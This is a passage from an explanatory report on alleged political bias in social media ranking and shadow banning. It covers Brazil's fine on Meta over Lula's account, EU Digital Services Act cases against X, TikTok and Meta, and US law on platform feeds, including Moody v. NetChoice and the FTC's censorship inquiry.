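Lula's lawyer, Angelo Longo Ferraro, argued that Meta called everything an error without explaining why the errors hurt only one side. The internal records give this argument some support. On 19 October Meta listed at least six open, high-priority problems involving Lula's account. One cut his videos to six seconds when people shared them in Instagram Stories, and Meta had not yet identified the cause. Others affected comments on his posts.

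If six faults were independent and each was equally likely to hit either candidate, the chance that all six would hit the same one would be 1 in 32. But these faults were not a random sample, because the leaked records concerned Lula's account and outsiders have no comparable list for Bolsonaro's. Several faults might also have had a common cause, such as new software for handling candidates' accounts. The people running Lula's account could themselves have set the "custom filter" on comments that appears in the records. A full log of faults on both accounts would allow a fairer test of Ferraro's argument.

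Meta told the court on 20 October that it had put the required measures in place. A person would now review any automatic block on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, according to *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026). This was a sensible remedy for wrongly blocked advertisements, but it did not address the reach of unpaid posts, which was also part of Lula's complaint.

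### The fine and the police inquiry

On 10 November the electoral court unanimously fined Meta R$7.5 million. Hughes (2026), in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*, reported for the Associated Press that the sum was R$500,000 a day for 17–19 October and R$1 million a day for 20–25 October. Bellizze had ordered 17 measures to clarify what was happening. According to Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, he found that Meta had provided some of the information in a foreign language, as aggregated data or in generic statements, which made the claims hard to check.

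The court fined Meta for disobeying its orders, not for favouritism. Bellizze said that to find that Meta had tried to influence the result "would require compelling evidence of intent", tested in full proceedings. Macia (2026) reported in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir ordens sobre campanhas* that he also rejected a separate finding of disrespect for the courts. Meta's lawyers said there was no proof of unequal treatment. In a document filed before the hearing, the company argued that outside studies had ignored differences between the campaigns' digital strategies and had counted repeat views of videos.

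The fine is unlikely to deter Meta, since it was about 1.44% of what Brazilian campaigns declared spending with the company in 2026, according to *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season* (Lourenço, 2026). Meta's late and incomplete answers are weak evidence of bias. A company that feared what its records would reveal might gladly pay that much to keep them private, but one with nothing to hide might also answer poorly when given only days to explain a complicated system.

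The electoral court's investigation into whether Meta favoured a candidate remained open after the fine, with no deadline for a final judgment. The Federal Police opened their own inquiry the same day, on the orders of Supreme Court judge Flávio Dino. They are to investigate whether internet companies deliberately manipulated algorithms to help or hurt candidates, as well as suspected foreign funding of Bolsonaro's campaign and advertisements bought from abroad.

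### Outside manipulation and a platform's own restrictions

The Associated Press presented Romania as a precedent for the Brazilian case, but the accusations were different. Outsiders had allegedly manipulated TikTok's recommender into promoting a candidate in Romania, while the alleged harm in Brazil came from Meta's own filters, tools and restrictions. A closer precedent, which the AP also mentions, is a 2019 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court ordered Facebook to restore a political party's blocked page before the European elections.

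| | Romania | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a court | A candidate benefited from promotion that broke electoral law | Meta did not fully comply with court orders |
| Admitted by the company | A large network of fake accounts promoted Georgescu | Faults affected view counts, advertising and AI images |
| Alleged | Russia ran the campaign, and TikTok favoured Georgescu | Meta deliberately helped Bolsonaro |
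| Left open | How many views and votes Georgescu gained | How much reach Lula lost, and why some faults affected only him |

Brazil's judges also intervened earlier, ten days before the vote, and their order would have required little change from Meta if it was already treating the candidates equally. Romania's judges acted after more than nine million people had voted, when the only strong remedy left was to discard their ballots.

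Lula won by more than 4.4 million votes, so any bias against him did not decide who became president, though it may have reduced his vote. Iglesias Keller and colleagues think suspicion of Meta helped mobilize his supporters before the run-off, so the accusation may also have won him votes. His recovery from second place therefore can't show how much the restrictions mattered or whether the court's order worked.

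To settle the Romanian question, investigators would need TikTok's records of which recommendations followed fake activity. In Brazil, they would need a dated list of every restriction, fault and recommendation affecting each candidate, and the number of people who saw each post. The electoral court has granted Lula's coalition access to the documents Meta submitted, except for technical details of Meta's AI filters and tools for detecting synthetic content, which remain confidential as trade secrets. But the coalition can check only what Meta chose to submit, which Bellizze has already found incomplete.

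## What have European regulators found?

The European Commission has fined X for breaking transparency rules and has provisionally found that TikTok's feed can harm users' mental health. It has not announced any finding that either platform's ranking favoured a party or candidate. A Dutch judge issued the clearest ruling on shadow banning, awarding $1.87 to one user.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

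The DSA places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. According to *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023), smaller platforms had to comply from February 2024, and these largest services from 25 August 2023. The Commission supervises the companies that run them and can fine those companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

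| Article | Duty | What it could mean for Ana's video |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Give users reasons for restricting their posts or accounts | If the platform demotes the video for breaking a rule, it must tell her what it did, why, and how to object |
| 27 | Disclose the main parameters of the recommender system | She can learn that viewing time affects ranking, but not what score her video got |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections | A very large platform must consider whether its ranking could spread false information about voting |
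| 38 | Offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiling | On a very large platform, her neighbours can choose a feed that ignores what they watched before |
| 40 | Give researchers access to data | Researchers can study how widely posts about polling stations spread |

Article 17 covers only restrictions that a platform imposes because it considers content illegal or contrary to its terms. If Ana's video ranks low because a model predicts that few people will watch it, the platform doesn't have to explain the ranking to her. A ranking model that had learned to show fewer posts with links, as X's may have, could therefore cut an author's reach without the platform having to tell the author why.

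Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act mainly require companies to manage risks, so a company could break them by failing to check for political bias even if its feed turned out to be balanced. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, listed algorithmic amplification among the recurring risks to elections and public debate. This does not mean the board found that any platform had distorted an election.

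### The user who sued X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, tested Article 17 after X restricted his account in October 2023. He had shared a news report about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for images of child sexual abuse, and X's automated system for detecting such material had apparently flagged the post. Other users told him that they could not find his account. He emailed X twice and got a stock reply. In January 2024, after he had sued, X's lawyers confirmed that the post had triggered a temporary restriction and that a review had found it broke no rule.

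X admitted in court that one user's account had not been suggested when people tried to mention him, and that his posts had been missing from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X argued that it did not have to explain this under Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which it said covers restrictions on specific posts, not on whole accounts. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) disagreed, because hiding an account also hides its posts. X also said that it could not be expected to explain its restrictions at such a scale, but the judge answered that the DSA places more obligations on large platforms, not fewer.

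The judge found that X had breached Article 17 and its contract with Mekić, who paid for a subscription. X's terms let it withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the judge considered unfair to consumers. The $1.87 refunded about six days of his $9.68 monthly fee. X also had to give him a proper point of contact. But the court refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully, because Mekić now knew the reasons for the restriction and had not claimed any harm from the breach of Article 17.

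X had admitted the restriction, so Mekić did not have to prove it. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) points out that users would struggle to prove a subtler demotion in a feed without help from regulators, auditors or researchers who can see the platform's data. Leerssen also describes a Belgian case in which Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, won €27,279 from Meta over undisclosed limits on his visibility. That case relied on data protection law because the events took place before the DSA applied.

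Mekić also used data protection law to request the information X held about him. X gave him notes from Guano, its internal moderation system, but blacked out large parts as trade secrets. In April 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the full notes and ruled mostly in his favour, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). The court let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, but found that X had not shown that revealing the labels on his account would help anyone evade its systems. MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026) reports that X would have to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to comply.

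A request like this can reveal how a platform has labelled an account. But Mekić needed two and a half years and several court hearings to get the notes about a restriction that lasted only days, and few users would go to such trouble.

### A public database of platform decisions

Online platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database, which the Commission opened in September 2023. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and statistical study of the database, calls it "revolutionary" compared with earlier transparency reports and audits. Each statement must specify whether the platform removed a post, demoted it or restricted it in some other way, so in principle anyone can count demotions separately from removals.

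These counts are a poor guide to how often platforms reduce visibility. The companies report their own decisions (*The DSA Transparency Database*, 2023), and studies have found large differences in what they submit, according to *Record Sufficiency* (2026). If one platform reports ten million demotions in a month and a similar one reports 100,000, the first may demote far more posts, or the second may be leaving most of its demotions out. A restriction that a platform never explains to the user, like the one on Mekić's account, may not appear in the database.

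The database is even less useful for detecting political bias. Statements contain no personal data, so researchers can't use them to compare left-wing and right-wing accounts that behave similarly. An entry for Ana's video could show which rule the platform used to demote it and whether software made the decision, but not how many views she lost. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories to the rules in platforms' terms. That could make the stated reasons more precise, but it can't recover decisions that platforms left out.

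### What X's fine was for

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023. In January 2025 it demanded internal documents about X's recommender system and any recent changes to it, according to EUbusiness' *EU expands probe into X under digital services act* (2025). It also asked for access to technical interfaces for studying moderation and how accounts go viral, and ordered X to preserve records of changes to its algorithms between 17 January and 31 December 2025.

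Outside researchers lack these kinds of records. The preservation order covered Germany's election in February 2025 and November 2025, when Musk said the feed had become "purely AI". It did not cover July 2024, the month in which Graham and Andrejevic suspected X had boosted Musk's posts, although the demand for documents about recent changes might have covered it. The Commission keeps such evidence confidential, so outsiders can't tell what X handed over.

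On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches, none of which was political bias in ranking. The Commission didn't publish the 183-page decision, but the Republican-led Judiciary Committee of the US House of Representatives released it in January 2026. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, describes the evidence:

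- **Blue checkmark.** X sold "verified" status without meaningful identity checks. Its reviewers spent an average of only 53 to 79 seconds on each application.
- **Advertising archive.** The search tool made users wait three minutes and 20 seconds for every report, even an empty one. Users also couldn't search by the content of an advertisement or by who had paid for it.
- **Researchers' access to data.** X approved no applications before 26 January 2024 and had rejected 95.8% of them by that May. Its terms also banned automated collection of public posts.

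The decision cites a study by the Institut des Systèmes Complexes de Paris Île-de-France, which found that the archive contained only 58% of the advertisements X had shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024. The Commission's own research supported this finding. Anyone who relied on the archive to study political advertising could therefore have missed a large share of it.

The checkmark finding involved ranking, because X showed subscribers' replies more prominently and gave the biggest boost to those who paid most. The Commission called this a way to "pay for reach" and counted it as part of what made the checkmark deceptive. People of any political leaning could buy the boost, and the Commission did not find that it helped one side.

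### The unfinished investigation of X's recommender

On 26 January 2026, days after X published the code for its Grok-based recommender, the European Commission widened its investigation into how X manages the risks of its recommender systems. It also announced a separate investigation into the use of Grok on X, including the risk that Grok would spread manipulated sexual images (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

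X drew up a plan to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. It promised to improve the archive's search tool, process researchers' applications faster, give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop banning them from collecting it with software. The Board for Digital Services judged the plan insufficient in June 2026, partly because of its audit arrangements. The Commission accepted it on 16 July after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

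X has six months, until mid-January 2027, to carry out the plan and must then submit an independent audit. The changes should make it easier to test X's feed for bias, but they don't show whether it is biased. The investigation into X's recommender system appears to still be open, three years after the proceedings began.

### TikTok, elections and rabbit holes

In December 2024, after Romania annulled its presidential election, the Commission opened a case against TikTok over how it handled risks to elections. The case was still open a year later, according to Pingen. On 5 December 2025 the Commission accepted TikTok's promise to show complete advertisements in its public archive and update the archive within 24 hours. That should help people who study ordinary advertising, but it would probably have revealed little about Romania, where much of the money went to influencers.

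On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding against TikTok's For You feed. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the Commission says that the feed can draw people into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, and that this can harm their mental health. The finding does not concern elections, and TikTok can still contest it.

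Officials told reporters that the TikTok case was the first in which EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators obtained TikTok's internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules because they were studying the effect of repetition. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

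One official said the investigators had not needed the exact algorithm. A regulator could use similar tests to check whether today's feed favours a party, but they could not show what happened in Romania in 2024.

As a remedy, the Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, instead of on signals such as how long they watch. This could still affect politics. If TikTok did it for all videos, feeds might become calmer but more one-sided, as they did in Milli and colleagues' experiment on Twitter.

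In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would ban platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation directly inspired this rule.

### Meta's political demotions and the choice of feed

A Commission case against Meta, opened in April 2024, deals more directly with political visibility. Leerssen wrote in August 2024 that the case covered Meta's demotion of political content and whether the company had met its duties to inform users and let them object. Meta began to reverse its limits on political posts in January 2025, but this does not settle whether it had broken the law before then. Meta might argue that Article 17 did not apply because it had limited a whole subject without judging that any post broke its rules.

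The Commission's latest preliminary finding in these proceedings, on 3 December 2026, was that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that scam advertisements posed to users (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

The Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom took Meta to court over Article 38 of the Digital Services Act, which gives users the right to a feed without profiling. On 2 October 2025 a judge ordered Meta to make this option easier to find on Facebook and Instagram, and to keep a user's choice in place after they closed the app or moved to another part of it. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

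The courts considered the case urgent partly because the Netherlands was to elect a new parliament on 29 October. A later ruling suspended the order until the end of the year because two weeks was not a realistic deadline. Meta introduced the changes the first judge had ordered on 6 January 2026, after the election.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order in March and raised the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. For this appeal, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the DSA, but it said it would dispute the finding in full proceedings.

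The court based its decision on users' freedom to gather information, which can matter even if their opinions stay the same. It did not need to find that a lasting choice of feed changes political attitudes, and Meta's 2020 experiments suggest that the effect may be small.

### A German order for election data

Researchers can also go to national courts when a platform refuses them data. In February 2026, the Berlin Court of Appeal ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public data about Hungary's April election, including posts' reach and engagement. Reuters' *German court orders X to grant data access for Hungary election research* (2026) notes that the group and its fellow plaintiff, the Society for Civil Rights, had failed to get similar data for Germany's 2025 election.

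A lower court had ruled that the case belonged in Ireland, where X has its EU headquarters. The appeals court decided that German courts could hear it because X's refusal was obstructing research in Germany. X could not appeal, and the plaintiffs could ask for penalty payments if it did not comply. Other researchers now have a precedent for suing in their own country, which may save them time before an election.

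This kind of data is more representative than what a few test accounts see. Researchers could use it to compare how widely each side's posts spread, but they would need internal records to explain any difference. Approved researchers can request non-public data through a separate route in Article 40.

### The French criminal inquiry into X

French prosecutors are investigating whether X or the people who run it committed crimes. The inquiry began in early 2025 after members of parliament complained, according to Morales (2026) in *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*. It concerns alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data, and prosecutors later added suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and the creation of sexual deepfakes by Grok.

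French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026. The allegations included boosting engagement for far-right extremist content, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which cites the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Musk did not attend questioning on 20 April.

On 7 May prosecutors announced that investigating judges had taken over the case. The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which in France comes before any decision to hold a trial. According to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026), Johanna Brousse, head of the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, again called for this step against Musk in a book announced in August.

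Musk has denied the initial accusations and called the investigation "politically motivated". Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) mentions no research behind the algorithm allegation. The search may have given investigators internal records that outside auditors have never seen, but neither it nor the formal investigation establishes that X manipulated its feed. Prosecutors might also find bias but no crime, so a decision to drop the case would not show that the feed was neutral.

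### Censorship, delay and secrecy

Critics of the DSA, especially in the United States, say it lets officials censor speech. Their concern has some basis, because "systemic risk" to public debate is vague and a company facing a fine of up to 6% of its turnover might demote lawful posts to be safe. Commission officials said, correctly, that the TikTok case was not about removing content, but they do want TikTok to change how it ranks lawful videos, which would affect how many people see them.

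X's fine is much harder to call censorship. X can fix all three breaches without deleting or demoting anything, and the action plan gives the public more information. Article 17 can also protect critics of the EU. X hid Mekić's account after he shared criticism of an EU proposal, and a judge relied on EU law to hold that X should have told him why.

Techdirt, a technology blog, objects that Article 17 requires platforms to explain their moderation decisions to trolls and could effectively outlaw hiding malicious users without telling them. Leerssen has warned about the cost of these explanations and the risk that spammers will learn from them, but considers these problems mostly theoretical while platforms so often fail to comply. Article 17 has limited exceptions for misleading commercial content and for law enforcement.

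The Commission's slowness is harder to defend. In January 2025 it said its assessment of X was complex and had to take all relevant facts into account. Officials in the TikTok case said they had spent two and a half years building advanced investigative tools. Some delay is reasonable for the first cases under a new law, but X has changed its ranking model since the investigation began, and Romania has rerun its election. The Commission could still punish a company and deter others with a late finding, but it could not protect voters in the election that prompted the case.

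Officials also said they keep their testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. That concern makes sense for tests the Commission will use again, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results of a finished investigation. Fabbri notes that researchers could in principle reproduce most of the evidence against X without confidential information. He suspects the secrecy comes more from the Commission's habits in competition cases than from any real risk to business secrets.

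Secrecy would be even more harmful if the European Commission found that a platform had favoured a candidate. The Venice Commission has objected to annulling elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone, and the same objection would apply to a finding of political bias based on secret tests.

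## What can American regulators and courts do?

European regulators can require a platform to explain its demotions and offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. American officials have less power over feeds because the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government, not from private companies. A platform can therefore downrank a candidate without violating the candidate's First Amendment rights, and a state that orders it to stop may be violating the platform's.

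If a platform in the United States downranked Ana's video, her legal position would depend on the reason.

| Reason for the downranking | Position in US law |
|---|---|
| The platform's rules disfavour such videos | A state probably can't override the platform's choice |
| A model predicts that few people will watch it | The Supreme Court has not decided whether this kind of ranking is protected speech |
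| A federal agency threatened the company | Ana could sue the agency, but would have to show that the threat caused the downranking |
| The platform broke its own published policy | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, might allege deception |
| The platform agreed with its rivals to suppress such videos | The agreement might break competition law |

### Ranking as protected speech

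In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing political views. Texas barred them from "censoring" posts because of their viewpoint, and counted it as censoring to "de-boost" a post or deny it equal visibility. Florida barred platforms from deprioritizing posts by or about political candidates, according to the case text on FindLaw (2024). Two trade associations whose members include Facebook and YouTube, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), challenged both laws. One federal appeals court kept Florida's law on hold, while another sided with Texas and held that content moderation was "not speech."

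The U.S. Supreme Court (2024) addressed this disagreement in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on cases about older media. The Court had ruled that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply to criticism, and that Massachusetts could not make parade organizers include a gay and lesbian group. The newspaper and the organizers had each combined other people's speech into an expressive product of their own. A shopping mall, by contrast, had to let people hand out leaflets, because its owner did not claim to be expressing anything.

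Justice Kagan put Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage in the same category as newspapers and parades. Both companies write rules about which messages they disfavour, then use software to remove, label or demote those messages. She considered it irrelevant that the platforms accept most posts, or that few people would mistake a user's opinion for Facebook's.

Texas said feeds were skewed against conservatives and that it wanted to correct them. The Court rejected that aim, holding that a state may not change private speech to create what it considers a better balance. Even a perfect audit showing that a platform's rules favoured one party would therefore not justify a law requiring balance. An order like Brazil's, which required Meta to treat two candidates equally, would be very hard to defend in the United States. But the Court said governments could still enforce competition law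 and regulate platforms in many other ways.

Only five of the nine justices joined the whole opinion. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson accepted the general principles but did not join the part applying them to Texas's law. The other three agreed only with the decision to send the cases back to the lower courts.

### Feeds that follow only the user

In a footnote in *Moody*, the Court said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", giving people whatever they seem to want without applying any rules about content. If Ana's video ranked low only because a model predicted that few people would watch it, *Moody* would not settle whether the ranking was the platform's speech.

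Few large feeds rank posts solely by predicting how users will behave. X's formula is built on such predictions, but its staff decided how heavily a report should count against a post, and its filters can remove posts that Grok labels as violent. A court could treat the filters as editorial judgments and still be unsure whether the weights in the formula are too.

Writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital-rights group, McBrien (2024) argues in *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* that the ruling clearly protects only curation that enforces a platform's content guidelines. On this reading, platforms would have to show that their other choices are expressive too, and a company that insists its feed merely reflects what users want weakens its claim that the feed is its own speech. EFF emphasizes the opinion's broader statement that selecting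 and organizing other people's speech is itself expression. The footnote supports McBrien's narrow reading, although the broader statement could cover much ordinary ranking.

Google's November 2026 lawsuit to block a California law that bans certain feeds for users under 16 may test this question. Google argues that choosing YouTube's next video is publishing. It also relies on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from many legal claims over what their users post. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube* that fines of up to $50,000 per affected minor are due to start on 1 January 2027.

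The court could therefore decide the case without ruling on whether recommendations are speech. In July 2026, a federal appeals court did something similar when it kept on hold another Texas law, which concerns children's use of social media. It found that the law conflicted with federal law and did not rule on the First Amendment question, according to CCIA's *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reaffirms Bar on Restrictive Texas Internet Law* (2026).

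### Where the Texas and Florida laws stand

The Supreme Court did not strike down either law in *Moody*. The trade associations had brought a "facial" challenge, in which a plaintiff asks a court to invalidate a whole law instead of one use of it. To win, they must show that the number of unconstitutional applications is substantial compared with the law's legitimate ones. The lower courts had considered little besides the main feeds. The Supreme Court told them to work out what else the laws covered, which might include direct messages, Gmail's filters or customer reviews on Etsy.

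Earlier orders blocking both laws remained in place after the ruling, according to *Moody Decision Confirms First Amendment Protects Online Platforms* (Sieff, Kumar and Gossett, 2024). The Texas case then returned to the trial court. In CCIA's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), the trade associations argue that the entire law should be struck down because it principally regulates the main feeds.

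The laws also require platforms to explain some of their decisions, and *Moody* left open whether that is constitutional. Florida's law gives a platform seven days to provide a "thorough rationale" when it removes or alters a post. Texas's law requires an explanation and a chance to appeal when a platform removes one. The appeals court in the Florida case thought explaining millions of decisions a day would burden platforms' speech too heavily. The court in the Texas case thought platforms could expand the complaint systems they already had.

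Requirements like these could do more about shadow banning than a ban on viewpoint discrimination, because platforms would have to tell users about a restriction but could still decide what a feed shows. However, the Texas requirement applies only to removals, so a platform would not have to tell Ana that it had downranked her video.

### When the government asks for less reach

The First Amendment also bars officials from threatening a platform into suppressing lawful speech, though they may criticize a post or try to persuade the company to act. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of making such threats over posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. One of the five users was Jay Bhattacharya, the Stanford professor whose "Trends Blacklist" tag later appeared in the Twitter Files.

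In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court. Plaintiffs must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court could remedy. Because these plaintiffs wanted an order covering officials' future conduct, they also had to show that they were likely to be harmed again. The majority found too little evidence that the officials had caused the past restrictions or were likely to cause more. Platforms had their own reasons to moderate and had restricted some of this material before the officials contacted them. Much of the contact had also died down by the time of the lawsuit.

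The standing requirement is especially hard to meet for people whose reach a platform has secretly reduced. Suppose an official asks a platform to limit videos about polling stations, and the platform downranks Ana's the next day. If the platform was already enforcing a rule against such videos, it might have downranked hers anyway, so she would need the company's internal records to show that the request made the difference. If the platform never told her about the downranking, she might not even know she had a reason to sue.

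The Court did not decide whether officials had coerced the platforms, so the ruling neither cleared the Biden administration nor found that it had censored anyone. The judges whom the Louisiana Attorney General quotes as describing "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign" were the three dissenters and the trial judge.

Missouri and Louisiana settled with the Trump administration in March 2026. The agreement, which a judge approved, bars the Surgeon General's office and two other federal agencies from using threats to make Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube suppress protected speech. It lasts ten years but covers only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the two states' official posts, according to Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms*. The agencies may still give platforms information and tell them that a post is wrong.

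The government admitted no wrongdoing in the Missouri v. Biden settlement, although *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (Office of Senator Eric Schmitt, 2026) says that the settlement "concludes" that the federal government censored Americans. The Trump administration also had little political reason to defend its predecessor, so its willingness to settle is weak evidence about what Biden's officials did. The Justice Department (2026) settled a related lawsuit by the writer Alex Berenson in May.

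Lawsuits over government pressure on platforms can succeed. According to Techdirt, a court ruled in April 2026 that former attorney general Pam Bondi had violated the First Amendment by demanding that platforms suppress speech and boasting about it on Fox News. Meta had removed groups that she objected to, and Apple had removed apps. It is much easier to prove what caused a removal when an official publicly takes credit for it.

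### The FTC's inquiry into "tech censorship"

In February 2025 the FTC asked the public how platforms restrict users because of their speech or affiliations. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Technology Platform Censorship* names shadow banning and suggests three ways in which it could be illegal:

- **Deception.** A company misleads users if it promises one policy and follows another. The FTC asked whether platforms had kept to their public statements, and whether those statements matched what executives said internally.
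- **Unfairness.** A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC asked about lost income and audiences, and whether users had a real chance to appeal.
- **Collusion.** Competing companies may break the law if they agree on what to suppress. The FTC asked whether platforms had coordinated with one another or with advertisers.

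Deception is the most promising basis for a case about shadow banning, because the FTC would be judging a company's own statements, not which posts deserve an audience. If a platform secretly downranked some accounts while repeating Twitter's 2018 claim that it did not shadow ban, the case would depend on whether ordinary users understood "shadow ban" as narrowly as Twitter did.

A company could avoid future liability by stating in its terms that it may limit any post's reach. That would be more honest, but it wouldn't tell a user whether the company had limited theirs. *Fake News*, a legal paper on George Mason University's website, argues that the FTC's theories would all fail in court, even if the First Amendment didn't apply.

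The inquiry drew more than 3,000 comments. They may help investigators find broken promises but, like the complaints Human Rights Watch gathered, they can't be used to measure political bias. When the FTC announced the inquiry, it called platform censorship "potentially illegal" before it had gathered the evidence.

The FTC later investigated whether YouTube broke its own policies when it banned accounts or demoted content. In August 2026 the agency was preparing a possible lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *FTC Probing YouTube Over Social Media Policies* (2026), though some career staff privately disagreed with bringing one. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said of platforms that month, "Whatever your policies are, you have to follow them." The agency does not appear to have sued so far.

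The FTC has used the collusion theory against advertising agencies rather than platforms. In April 2026, it and eight states accused WPP, Publicis and Dentsu of illegally agreeing on "brand safety" standards that cost conservative publishers advertising revenue, according to PPC Land's *FTC sues WPP, Publicis and Dentsu over brand safety collusion*. All three settled without admitting wrongdoing, UPI reported. The FTC reached a similar settlement with Havas in July, so the six largest agencies are now under such orders. These cases could affect which websites make money, but they are not evidence that any platform downranked conservative posts.

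### Complaints from both political sides

Conservatives have put more evidence before American courts and investigators, partly because they began earlier. The lawsuit that became *Murthy* produced records of officials' contacts with platforms, and the House Judiciary Committee began demanding more records from technology companies in February 2023. In September 2025 Google told the committee that pressure from the Biden administration had been "unacceptable and wrong", according to PPC Land's *Google reverses censorship policies after congressional probe*. Google's statement is good evidence that officials pressed it to restrict posts, but it doesn't show how many posts lost reach as a result, or that Google's ranking system was biased against conservatives.

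The opposite complaint is that platforms with owners friendly to President Trump now favour his side. On 26 January 2026 California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, accused TikTok of suppressing criticism of Trump and launched a review of whether it had broken state law. TikTok's Chinese owner had transferred its US business to a majority American-owned joint venture the week before, as Reuters' *California's Newsom accuses TikTok of suppressing Trump criticism* (2026) reported. TikTok blamed a systems failure.

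Newsom's office said it had "independently confirmed instances" of suppression but did not elaborate, according to Shepparton News. It gave Politico the example of a direct message containing the word "Epstein" that TikTok refused to send, according to Engadget's *California will investigate TikTok's alleged censorship of anti-Trump posts*. This shows that TikTok blocked a message, but not that it downranked political videos. A better test would have been to send the same word, other names and ordinary words from many accounts, and to repeat this after the fault was fixed.

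California may have more freedom to regulate direct messages than feeds, because the Supreme Court suggested in *Moody* that passing on a private message might not be expression by the platform. Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of California announced investigation into TikTok over alleged censorship* (2026) lists the state's investigation of TikTok as under deliberation, and California does not appear to have announced a result.

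A second complaint came during early voting for the midterms. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an anti-Trump protest movement, for several hours. *Social Media When Elections Are Close* (McSherry, 2026) lists Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation, among the critics. Meta blamed "mistakes" and denied deliberate interference, which would be harder to prove than the suspension itself.

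The published audits of X and TikTok, rather than either of these incidents, are the best evidence that feeds have favoured the right. An American regulator could use those audits to decide which records to demand, but under *Moody* a proven skew would not by itself be illegal. It could support a deception case if the company had promised political neutrality.

The Congress elected in November 2026 will not sit until January 2027, so its committees cannot yet investigate the midterms. Once seated, they could demand Meta's records of the No Kings suspension, or the ranking settings X used during the campaign, without ordering either company to change its feed.
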